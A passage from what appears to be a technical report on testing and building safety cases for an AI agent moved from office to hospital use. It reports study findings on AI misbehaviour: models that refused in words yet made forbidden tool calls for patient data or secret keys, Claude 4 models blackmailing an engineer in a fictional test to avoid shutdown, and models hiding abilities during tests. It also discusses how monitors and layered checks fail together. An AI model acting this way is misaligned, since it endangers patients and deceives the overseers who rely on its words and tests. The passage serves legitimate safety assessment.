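The EU also starts from the maker's intended purpose but has no equivalent of the US exemption for reviewable advice. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as logging and human oversight for AI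 in devices that need an outside assessment, although the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to loosen how the Act applies to medical devices. The Act lets makers of systems that keep learning set out changes in advance, much as a US change control plan does.

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which let manufacturers certify much of their software themselves. Its regulator, the MHRA, has planned to move more software into classes that need outside assessment, and runs a scheme called AI Airlock to test how the rules should apply to AI products. In 2023 it also agreed principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on tools that record consultations, a tool that only transcribes speech may not be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is, so a hospital that uses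 an agent only to take notes may still be using a medical device.

### Are medical rules enough?

A company whose agent has worked safely in offices could argue that it only needs to add medical rules before the agent enters a hospital. The best evidence for this is that medical knowledge no longer seems to be the main obstacle. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) cites a *Nature Medicine* paper in which Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. GPT-5.5 rarely reached a wrong conclusion in the record tasks. Its typical faults, such as leaving out a required item or not placing an order it had recommended, resemble those in office work. Better checklists and end-of-task checks should reduce them in both settings. The hospital could also reuse the monitor, the separate identities and the logs.

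However, rules can act only on what the system knows and what the agent tries to do. A dose rule will not reveal that a specialist at another hospital stopped the drug last week, and a ban on harmful orders will not lead to a blood test that nobody requested. In an office, a colleague often notices an omission before it matters, but a patient may not, and the evidence on physicians suggests that a busy approver may not either. A record of safe office use also doesn't show how often the agent overlooks declining kidney function.

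The claim is close to true for paperwork that staff read and check against the record before it goes out. It fails for treatment advice and prescribing, where the hospital also needs access to complete and recent records, checks for missing actions, a measure of how often its approvers catch errors, and results from patients like its own. It may also need medical device approval. None of this requires a different core, but a hospital that cannot meet these requirements should limit the agent to drafting and retrieval, with the original entries one click away.

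## Testing, and how far results carry from one domain to another

A hospital needs test results from work like its own before it lets an agent do more than draft text and retrieve information. An agent's failure rate depends on which tasks it gets as well as how well it does each one, so the rate measured in an office may be far lower than the rate on a ward.

### One core, two failure rates

An operational profile is a list of the types of task a system gets in use, with the share of each. The chance that the next task fails is a weighted sum:

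P(failure) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each w is the share of tasks of one type, and each f is the chance that a task of that type fails. In the example below, the core has the same four failure rates in an office and a hospital, and only the mix of tasks differs.

| Type of task | Failure rate | Office share | Office failures per 100,000 tasks | Hospital share | Hospital failures per 100,000 tasks |
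|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 0.0001 | 80% | 8 | 50% | 5 |
| Routine changes | 0.001 | 18% | 18 | 30% | 30 |
| Irreversible actions | 0.01 | 1.9% | 19 | 15% | 150 |
| Rare emergencies | 0.05 | 0.1% | 5 | 5% | 250 |
| All tasks | | 100% | 50 | 100% | 435 |

The overall failure rate is 0.0005 in the office and 0.00435 in the hospital, nearly nine times as high. At 1,000 tasks a day, the office has one failure every two days and the hospital more than four a day.

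Emergencies account for a tenth of the office's failures but more than half of the hospital's, so a developer who uses office data to improve the core may work on the wrong tasks for the hospital. Halving the hospital's failure rate for emergencies would prevent 125 failures per 100,000 tasks, compared with 2.5 for lookups.

A failed lookup and a wrong drug each count as one failure in the sum. A team should therefore use its impact profile to calculate a separate total for failures that could do serious harm.

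To estimate the shares, a team can count the tasks that staff do now, or run the agent in shadow mode, where it works on real cases but its output has no effect. Tuan and Sanyal's bank agent was in shadow mode when it missed the two sanctions matches. The shares can change after launch, for example if staff come to trust the agent and give it harder work, so the team has to keep counting tasks.

### How many trials a claim needs

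If an agent fails each trial with probability p, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a team needs enough trials that an agent with rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
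|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

A quick approximation is 3 ÷ p.

A good agent can fail such a test by bad luck. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. A team can allow for this by planning a longer test, since about 4,740 trials with no more than one failure support the same claim as 2,995 with none. It has to choose the length and the permitted number of failures beforehand. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, the result will support the claim with less than 95 per cent confidence.

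If engineers fix the fault behind a failure, the failure-free count goes back to zero, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence in it. In an agent, the fix may be a reworded instruction, which can affect every task.

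### When the arithmetic misleads

The calculation holds only if the trials have the same mix of tasks as real use. A random sample of 2,995 office tasks contains about three emergencies. If the agent handles all three without a failure, that rules out only failure rates above 63 per cent for emergencies. The test would therefore support a claim about office work as a whole but almost none about emergencies. A team that needs a claim about emergencies has to test them separately.

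The trials also have to be independent. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran each test configuration three times and warn that the three runs tend to agree because they use the same model and scenario text. If repeated runs always agreed, running 1,000 scenarios three times each would provide only 1,000 independent trials, which would support a claim of 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

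Missed failures weaken the claim too. If the grader detects only half of all failures, 2,995 trials with no recorded failures support a claim of at most 2 failures in 1,000. Graders can also disagree. In the tests by Millstone and colleagues, external enforcement raised the share of work that was both safe and useful by 21.8 percentage points when one model graded the results and by 19.1 points when another did.

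Published tests are also weak because a model may have seen the answers in training. Dantas and colleagues list this as a risk for all the research they reviewed. They could rate the risk of bias in 32 of the 38 studies and considered it low in only six. A hospital should keep some of its own test cases private so that they don't end up in training data.

None of this arithmetic applies to attackers, who choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. If one input in 10,000 makes an agent leak a record, an attacker who finds that input can send it every time.

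### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Running an agent in simulation can be cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on roughly 17,500 runs, less than a cent each. At that price, 3 million runs would cost about $20,000 and 3 billion about $20 million. Their runs were short, though, and a clinical case may take dozens of tool calls. It is much harder to write 3 million different realistic cases and know the right answer to each. Physical trials are also slow. At one a minute, a single robot would need about 5,700 years to complete 3 billion.

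Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by considering operating time. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it. They calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing as:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they wrote their original paper in response to requirements of this order, which demanded fewer than one failure in a billion hours.

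Other evidence, such as the record of similar systems, can justify more confidence before testing begins. But Littlewood and Strigini show that a short test then adds little. If the goal is a median of a million hours before the first failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours, the assessor must already come close to believing that the system meets the goal before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults also gives diminishing returns. In test data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364 time units. Over the same period, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about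 a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Multiplying the failure rates of separately tested parts is valid only if the parts fail independently. Measuring that independence directly takes as much testing as the whole system would need, so testing the parts separately does not avoid the limit.

These conclusions have lasted. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to demonstrate very high dependability soundly before software goes into operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest level, SIL 4, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

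The practical answer is to design the whole system so that nobody has to prove such a rate for its software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate mechanisms. For a robot, these could be a conventional speed limiter and brakes, whose failure rates engineers can estimate.

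### Using experience from another domain

Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, not of the product alone. When they wrote, there was no method for using test results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

The weighted sum gives an upper limit on the hospital's failure rate, as long as each type of task fails equally often in both places. In the example, emergencies are 50 times as common in the hospital as in the office, and no other type of task increases by as much, so the hospital's failure rate can be at most 50 times the office's. If 2,995 office trials without a failure support an office rate below 1 in 1,000, they also support a hospital rate below 1 in 20.

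That limit is loose because it allows for every office failure being an emergency. If the team had a failure rate for each type of task, it could calculate the hospital's rate directly, as in the table. Companies should therefore keep their test results by type of task, since a single overall score loses most of its value when the agent moves to another domain. The office results give no limit for types of task that never occurred in the office.

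Tasks with the same label can also differ. An "irreversible action" may mean sending an email in an office, which requires the right address, or giving a drug in a hospital, which requires a complete medical history. Someone who knows both jobs has to decide whether the failure rate measured in one is relevant to the other.

A long list of successful domains is weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. With no other evidence, the estimated chance that it succeeds next time is:

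(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Applied to domains, the formula gives a core with a good record in offices, security and warehouses a four in five chance of meeting its safety target in a hospital. It treats the new case as one more of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini think this is probably optimistic, because the new case may differ in some important way that nobody has seen before.

### Does safe behaviour carry over?

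Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models that have learned to refuse harmful requests refuse them everywhere. They used six models and simulated tools in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT operations. Most scenarios used a known trick to try to get the model to fetch protected data. In one run, a model queried patient records and exported a document while replying that it had to follow data protection rules.

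All six models sometimes refused in words and made the forbidden tool call anyway. Instructions that stressed safety reduced this, but it still happened in 219 runs, about one in 20. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them. A test that checked only the model's replies would have counted those 211 runs as safe.

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on how often the models avoided forbidden calls.

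| Model | Neutral instructions | Instructions that stress safety | Instructions that encourage tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The field mattered as much. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 98 per cent of employment runs but only 49 per cent of IT operations runs. Testing it only on employment tasks would not have revealed the lower rate in IT operations.

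Some of the high scores reflect inactivity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74 per cent of neutral runs. In runs where a model used at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 seemed safer when its instructions encouraged tool use, mainly because it unexpectedly used tools less. As with robots, testers should also count how often the agent fails to help. The percentages are not everyday failure rates, because most of the requests were attacks, and developers have since replaced most of these models.

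Blocking forbidden calls did not make the models noticeably less likely to try them, although the test could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 percentage points. With neutral instructions, blocking did reduce leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. A core can therefore look safe in one domain because of that domain's external checks, and behave badly in another where the checks have a gap.

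*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces one failure of this kind to training. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had been chat without tools, and the researchers think it did not prepare them to act as agents.

They then trained experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often each one misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas.

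| Training examples | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the model also explaining its values | About 3%, or about 1% with a training set nearly three times as large |
| Chats in which the model advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1%, with a far smaller training set |

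The version trained on advice chats, which looked least like the test, scored best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test improved the test score without improving the model's behaviour in the audits. A hospital should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on anything resembling the tests it cites, because a good score after such training is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

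Small changes in setting can also affect behavior. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that a different name makes the model act less like the character that safety training shaped. This is only one test of an old model, but companies often rename the agents they buy, so they should run the safety tests under the new name.

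The wider evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten kinds of failure, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, these tests covered the same failures and did not include new workplaces with different tools.

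In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI method for training models in traits such as truthfulness. One open model also improved in domains outside the training data, but the results with other models were much weaker. The researchers suggest that their training data may have been too poor for the newer models, or those models may have had less room to improve.

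Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic overall, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over well and some hardly at all, which is compatible with this judgement. Nobody can yet tell in advance which kind of training a given model has had, so a buyer has to test the behaviour in the new domain.

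Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Testers who check that reasoning for signs of trouble may therefore have less reasoning to read, and should judge an agent mainly by what it does.

### When two checks fail together

A team that cannot get a failure rate low enough may add a second check. Suppose each of two checks misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, both miss the same request 0.01 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the causes of failure are common to both, the result is:

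0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108%

Two checks can both miss a request because of a shared cause or for separate reasons. Shared causes defeat both checks on about 0.1 per cent of requests, so together they miss about one request in 1,000, instead of the one in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent. A third check with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared 0.1 per cent would remain.

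Checks built by different people with no contact can still fail together, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 1 per cent of requests are so misleading that each check misses half of them, and each misses about 0.5 per cent of the rest. Each check then misses about 1 per cent of all requests, and both miss about 0.25 per cent, which is 25 times the 0.01 per cent expected if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which using several separately written versions of a program improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

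A second copy of the agent's own model is an extreme case. It has the same training and gaps in knowledge, and hidden instructions that fool one copy may fool the other. If the copies shared, for example, 80 per cent of their causes of failure, adding the second would reduce misses only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Models used as graders also tend to favour their own output, according to earlier research that Tuan and Sanyal cite.

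The second copy can still help, because judging an action is a different task from choosing one. In the runs where models refused in words but acted anyway, a copy that only reviewed proposed actions might have stopped some of those actions. But each copy may also rely on the other to stop harmful actions. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attack, then requested four secret passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". A reviewing copy could approve the request for the same reason.

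A team can measure the overlap by testing the checker on the agent's own mistakes. In the example where the two checks share a tenth of their causes of failure, the second check misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests overall, but nearly 11 per cent of those the first has missed. A test with randomly planted errors would show only the 1 per cent miss rate.

A check that uses fixed logic, such as a policy engine, shares fewer causes of failure with a language model, because persuasive text cannot change how it applies a rule. But the policy engine and the agent may still rely on the same facts, so an outdated inventory can cause both to make errors. Each extra check should therefore use a different method and, where possible, a different source of facts.

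### What to retest in a new domain

| What changes | What may carry over | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Failure rates by type, if the tasks really are alike | Types that are new or more common, each with enough trials of its own |
| Tools | The policy engine's logic | Every tool and connector, counting forbidden calls as well as refusals in words |
| Instructions and the agent's name | Little | All safety tests, with the exact wording and name the domain will use |
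| Facts and language | Little | Local names, abbreviations and units; missing and outdated records |
| Attackers | Known attacks, as a starting point | Attacks through the domain's own channels, such as referral letters |
| Checkers and approvers | Fixed logic, if its facts are equally reliable | Each check, using mistakes the agent makes in this domain |

The team should run these tests in simulation twice, once with the external checks switched on and once with the checks only recording what they would have blocked. The second run shows how much safety in the domain depends on the checks, and so how much damage a gap in them could do.

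The hospital can use the results to decide which tasks to give the agent. Suppose it accepts at most one failure in 100 emergencies and one in 1,000 irreversible actions. It then needs 299 emergency trials and 2,995 irreversible-action trials, all without a failure. The core in the example, which fails in 5 per cent of emergencies and 1 per cent of irreversible actions, has practically no chance of passing either test. If the hospital sent all emergencies to staff, the agent's failures would fall from 435 to 185 per 100,000 incoming tasks. If it also required a person to carry out every irreversible action, they would fall to 35.

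An agent needs more testing as it gains autonomy, even if nothing else changes. Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts alone and reports afterwards, and require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. An agent that has passed tests for drafting prescriptions would need new tests before it could send them to the pharmacy, because a doctor may have been correcting its drafts without anyone recording the mistakes.

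## Building a safety case with a shared core and separate domain parts

Test results support narrow statements, such as a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for one type of task. Before a hospital lets an agent disconnect devices, someone has to connect those statements to the hospital's rules, policy engine, equipment and staff, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case sets out that reasoning. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a British defence standard that defines it as "a structured argument, supported by evidence", that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

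The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways adopted them after their own disasters. With a safety case, the regulator sets goals and the company has to argue that it meets them, which suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the three elements of a safety case. For the limit on laptop disconnections, they could be:

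- **Claim**, a statement that is either true or false: the agent never disconnects more than five laptops in an hour.
- **Evidence**, facts that people can check: in every test, the policy engine refused the sixth request.
- **Argument**, the reason the evidence supports the claim: every disconnection passes through the engine, and the engine keeps its count through a restart.

Most of the weaknesses are in the argument. For example, if the agent had a second route to the network equipment, the test results would still be correct but the claim would be false.

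Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found recurring gaps. Many safety cases relied on a system being no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Many lacked information on how independent, recent or complete their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring of the system in use. A claim should therefore come with a threshold, a date for its evidence, and a list of events that require a recheck.

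Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues cite the review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 as a warning of this. They also acknowledge critics who say there is little solid evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them mainly because the idea seems sensible. One precaution is to pay someone outside the project to look for ways the top claim could be false.

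### How older industries reuse a component

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed before anyone has chosen the car it will go into. The supplier writes down assumptions about the car and develops and tests the component against them. For example, the maker of a processor might assume that a separate circuit will restart the processor if it freezes. Each carmaker that buys the processor must check whether its design includes such a circuit. If not, the carmaker must change the car or the component, or show that the difference does not matter.

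The US Federal Aviation Administration applies a similar idea to aircraft software in its advisory circular AC 20-148, issued in 2004. The agency can accept the evidence for a reusable component, such as an operating system, and later aircraft projects can count that evidence toward their own certification. The component's developer has to state which certification objectives the evidence meets fully, which it meets partly, and which it leaves to the company that uses the component. The company seeking approval for an aircraft still has to show that the component is safe in that aircraft.

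A modular safety case divides the argument in the same way. Each module lists its claims and assumptions, and the assumptions must be justified in other modules. When part of the system changes, engineers need to recheck only its module and that module's links to the others.

These methods suit a language model less well than a processor. A processor's maker can list most of the conditions that matter, such as voltage and temperature, but a model may also be sensitive to conditions that nobody thought to list. In Anthropic's tests, for instance, changing the AI's name changed how often it misbehaved.

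### Ariane 5: an assumption that no longer held

The first Ariane 5 rocket flew on 4 June 1996 with navigation software from Ariane 4. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), it veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at a height of about 3,700 metres, then broke up and exploded. The software failed in the following way:

1. One function aligned the navigation units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 had a requirement for this, but Ariane 5 did not.
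2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A value related to that speed grew too large for the 16-bit number that was meant to store it, which can go no higher than 32,767.
3. Nothing in the software handled this error, so the navigation unit shut itself down.
4. The backup unit ran the same software and failed as well. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, describes the two failures as simultaneous.

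The software worked as specified and had performed well on Ariane 4. But that record depended on Ariane 4's flight path, and nobody checked whether the software's assumptions about the path held for Ariane 5. btw.media notes that the navigation system's specification left out Ariane 5's flight path, and that full-system tests used simulated navigation data instead of the real units. A test with the real units and the new flight path could have exposed the fault before launch.

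The function that failed on Ariane 5 had no use after lift-off. An agent core can also carry unneeded functions from one domain to another, such as an office web browser that a hospital ward does not need. The hospital should remove such tools, or its safety case will have to cover them.

### A safety case for the agent

The safety case for an agent with a shared core can have one part for the core, one for the policy engine and one for each domain. The team that maintains the core writes the core part. The examples below are illustrative.

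| Claim about the core | Evidence | Assumption about the domain |
|---|---|---|
| The loop can act only by sending requests to the tool boundary | Code review; attempts to reach the network directly | The domain blocks every other route |
| The loop stops within a second of a stop command | Tests at every stage of a task | Stopping halfway does no harm |
| The core names the wrong device in fewer than 1 in 1,000 alerts | 2,995 test alerts with no error | The domain's alerts resemble the test alerts |
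| The log shows every request and the version of the core | Tests with deliberate faults | The version in use is the one the team tested |

The last assumption needs a contract as well as a technical check. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a model in ways the customer does not control, so the customer cannot count on keeping the version it assured.

The core part of the safety case does not include the claim that the model will resist every hidden instruction, because nobody has evidence for that. Each domain part must therefore show that people will be safe even if the core requests the most harmful action its tools allow.

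The claims in the policy engine's part of the safety case are that the engine refuses any request if the rules do not permit it or a fact is missing, and that the agent cannot alter the rules or the facts. These claims depend on every request passing through the engine, the facts being true, and the rules expressing what is intended for the domain. They must not depend on the core rarely requesting anything dangerous, because then the engine's part and the core's part would rely on each other, and neither would establish that the system is safe.

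Each domain then has to show that the assumptions hold there, or do without the claims that depend on them.

| Assumption | Office | Hospital | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route bypasses the engine | Network equipment accepts commands only from the engine | The same, with pumps on a separate network | Motors accept commands only from the robot's safety controller |
| The facts are true | A weekly network scan confirms the inventory | Departments declare clinical uses, and staff check a sample | Staff test the sensors before each shift |
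| Stopping halfway does no harm | The user can call support | Alerts reach nurses by a separate route | The safety controller brings the robot to a stable position |
| Alerts resemble the test alerts | The same monitoring product and language | The team tests again with ward names and abbreviations | The team tests again with the robot's fault codes |

### "Contain it" in the hospital

The hospital's top claim might be that, with core version 2026-11 and the current rules, the agent is acceptably safe for responding to security alarms about office laptops and infusion pumps. The hospital also has to define "acceptably safe". Suppose it decides that the agent must never cut off a pump, may disconnect a laptop in clinical use at most once a year, and must never leave an alarm without a human response for more than five minutes. Five smaller claims support the top one.

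| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot stop or disconnect a pump | It has no tool for either, and the pump network rejects its credentials | List of tools; failed attempts to reach pumps from the agent's account |
| The agent disconnects a laptop only when the rules permit it | Every request passes through the engine | The engine's part of the case; tests just inside and outside each limit |
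| **Most likely to fail:** a laptop that the inventory lists as non-clinical has no clinical use | Each department declares how it uses its laptops | Signed declarations; spot checks |
| A pump alarm reaches a nurse within two minutes | The monitoring software alerts the nurse itself if the agent has not done so within one minute | Drills on day and night shifts, with the agent switched off |
| If the agent fails to contain a laptop, a person takes over within five minutes | The monitoring software calls the person on duty | Drills; records of past alarms |

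These claims hold even if the core misinterprets an alarm. If it picks the wrong laptop, someone loses working time, and the other safeguards still protect the patients. The core's error rate mainly affects how useful the agent is. A safety case for treatment advice would be much harder to make, because it would depend on how often the core is wrong and how often doctors notice.

The claim about clinical use is the weakest because staff can make it false without changing the agent, as in the example of the pharmacy's label printer, and the software would give no warning. But a change to the agent's tools or the core's version leaves a record that software can check automatically.

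Spot checks provide less reassurance than they seem to. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 office laptops, and the agent disconnects 200 a year. If staff inspect 60 at random and find no hidden clinical use, up to about 5 per cent of the laptops could still have one, at 95 per cent confidence. If the laptops that set off alarms are typical, the agent could then disconnect ten clinical laptops a year, when its limit is one. To support a claim that the agent stays within the limit, staff would have to inspect about 520 laptops and find no hidden clinical use. They would also have to repeat the inspection as people found new uses for the laptops.

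An automatic check would take less work. It could stop the engine from disconnecting any laptop that had contacted a pharmacy or ward system in the past week, regardless of the laptop's inventory entry. But it would miss a laptop that used a clinical service hosted outside the hospital, so the declarations would still be necessary.

### Linking the core to harm

The modular structure above resembles the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed in March 2025. Its top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system, who bears the risk, and whether that distribution is fair. The next level covers each complete system in its setting, and the level below that covers the models. A model built for one purpose has its own module, which can draw on a module about the general model it is based on.

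For the general model, Habli and colleagues adapt a scheme by Clymer and colleagues. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with it, or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues also advise developers to show with high confidence that the model does not engage in general behaviour such as hiding abilities during tests. They advise against labelling such behaviour safe or unsafe, and recommend assessing the safety risk once developers know where the model will be used. The core part of a safety case can follow the same advice by making specific claims about behaviour rather than claiming simply that "the core is safe".

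One of their examples traces a clinical danger to a model's training. A machine-learning system recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in dose can harm the heart or make blood pressure collapse. The system recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers changed the system's inputs and penalised large changes during training, the figure fell to 8 per cent. A hospital that buys a general core usually cannot retrain it, but it can address the same danger with a limit at the tool boundary.

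Another example is drug infusion in intensive care. The written procedure requires a prescription first, but in an emergency a nurse may have to start the drug before the doctor has time to write one. An agent that required an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. The hospital's part of the safety case should therefore describe how staff actually work.

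The BIG argument gives a structure for a safety case but no complete example for a general agent. Its illustrations come from separate projects, and it calls for case studies of real systems.

### Reusing an argument

Lee and colleagues offer templates for common situations, including a system that changes after approval and a system with no known correct answers to test it against. In their template for updates, the claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular change. A team supports this claim by showing that it controlled the change and can reverse it, that safety results did not get significantly worse, and that measurements taken during use stay within preset limits.

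A case study by an Australian research team shows how easily a well-formed argument can support too strong a conclusion. The team tested GPT-4o as a replacement for one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. No one knows the correct score for a bid, so the researchers measured disagreement between scorers. Across 200 synthetic bids, the rate of inconsistency was 3.0 per cent between two people and 2.8 per cent between a person and the model. Both rates were below the 5 per cent limit, and the researchers concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

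The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than one bid in 200. However, the person and the model could agree often and still choose badly if both favoured well-written bids over good ones. A hospital that used this template for treatment advice could have the same problem, because the agent might agree with its doctors even when they are wrong. Wherever possible, the hospital should compare the advice with what happened to the patients.

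### How the probabilities combine

A safety case with several parts raises the question of how likely the whole system is to be safe. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each layer a contract that states the probability that the layer delivers its guarantee if its assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

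Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents and bring them water if they need it. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules before the robot acts. The operational layer checks whether the robot has been assured for the current conditions, and keeps it out of one room because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer controls the robot's movement, and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

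If U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional layers deliver their guarantees, the chance that a run is safe is:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O)

The second and third terms matter because each layer receives only the plans that earlier layers let through. If the user layer removes the worst plans, the rest are easier for the later layers to handle. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with success rates of 95, 90 and 92 per cent.

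| What the team knows | Calculation | Chance that a run is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Only each layer's own rate | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) | At least 77.0% |
| That the layers fail independently | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 78.7% |
| How often layers fail together | 1 − (0.23 − 0.06 + 0.004) | 82.6% |
| How each layer does on runs that passed the earlier ones | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 85.7% |

The last two calculations are both exact and should agree if they describe the same system, but they differ because their illustrative inputs are inconsistent with each other. The paper also presents 83.0 per cent as a minimum, but the formula it uses gives a maximum, which is why the result exceeds the exact figure of 82.6 per cent. A team should not use that formula to claim that a system is safe.

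The first calculation is the most useful in practice because it needs no knowledge of how the layers affect each other. At worst, their failure rates add up. A hospital that accepts one serious failure in 10,000 tasks could allow each of three layers one in 30,000. Showing that a layer meets this limit would take about 90,000 trials without a failure. Even in the best result in the table, 85.7 per cent, about one run in seven is unsafe.

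A strong layer cannot make up for a weak one. If poor sensors reduced the operational layer's rate from 90 to 75 per cent, the best figure would fall from 85.7 to 71.4 per cent. Raising the other two layers' rates to 99 per cent would raise it only to about 77 per cent.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design needs at least these three stages, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Nobody can check the state of a corridor before the robot observes it, or a movement before it begins. This is convincing for robots, but disconnecting a laptop involves no continuous movement, so the third stage would add little. The argument also does not establish that three stages are enough.

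The authors admit that their formulas are not yet ready to certify a real system, and they describe several unsolved problems:

- **Estimating the probabilities.** Each step of an agent's work depends on the previous ones, so standard statistics for independent trials do not apply. The uncertainty also grows as a team combines more layers.
- **Shared models.** Layers that use the same language model can all fail together. The formulas count this as a single unsafe run, although it may do more harm because no layer is left to limit the damage.
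- **Changing conditions.** A contract promises nothing once its assumption fails. The authors would like the guarantee to weaken gradually, but nobody has a good way to measure how far the meaning of a plan has drifted from what the team tested.
- **Several agents.** The user layer checks a request from one person, and has no means of certifying messages from other agents.

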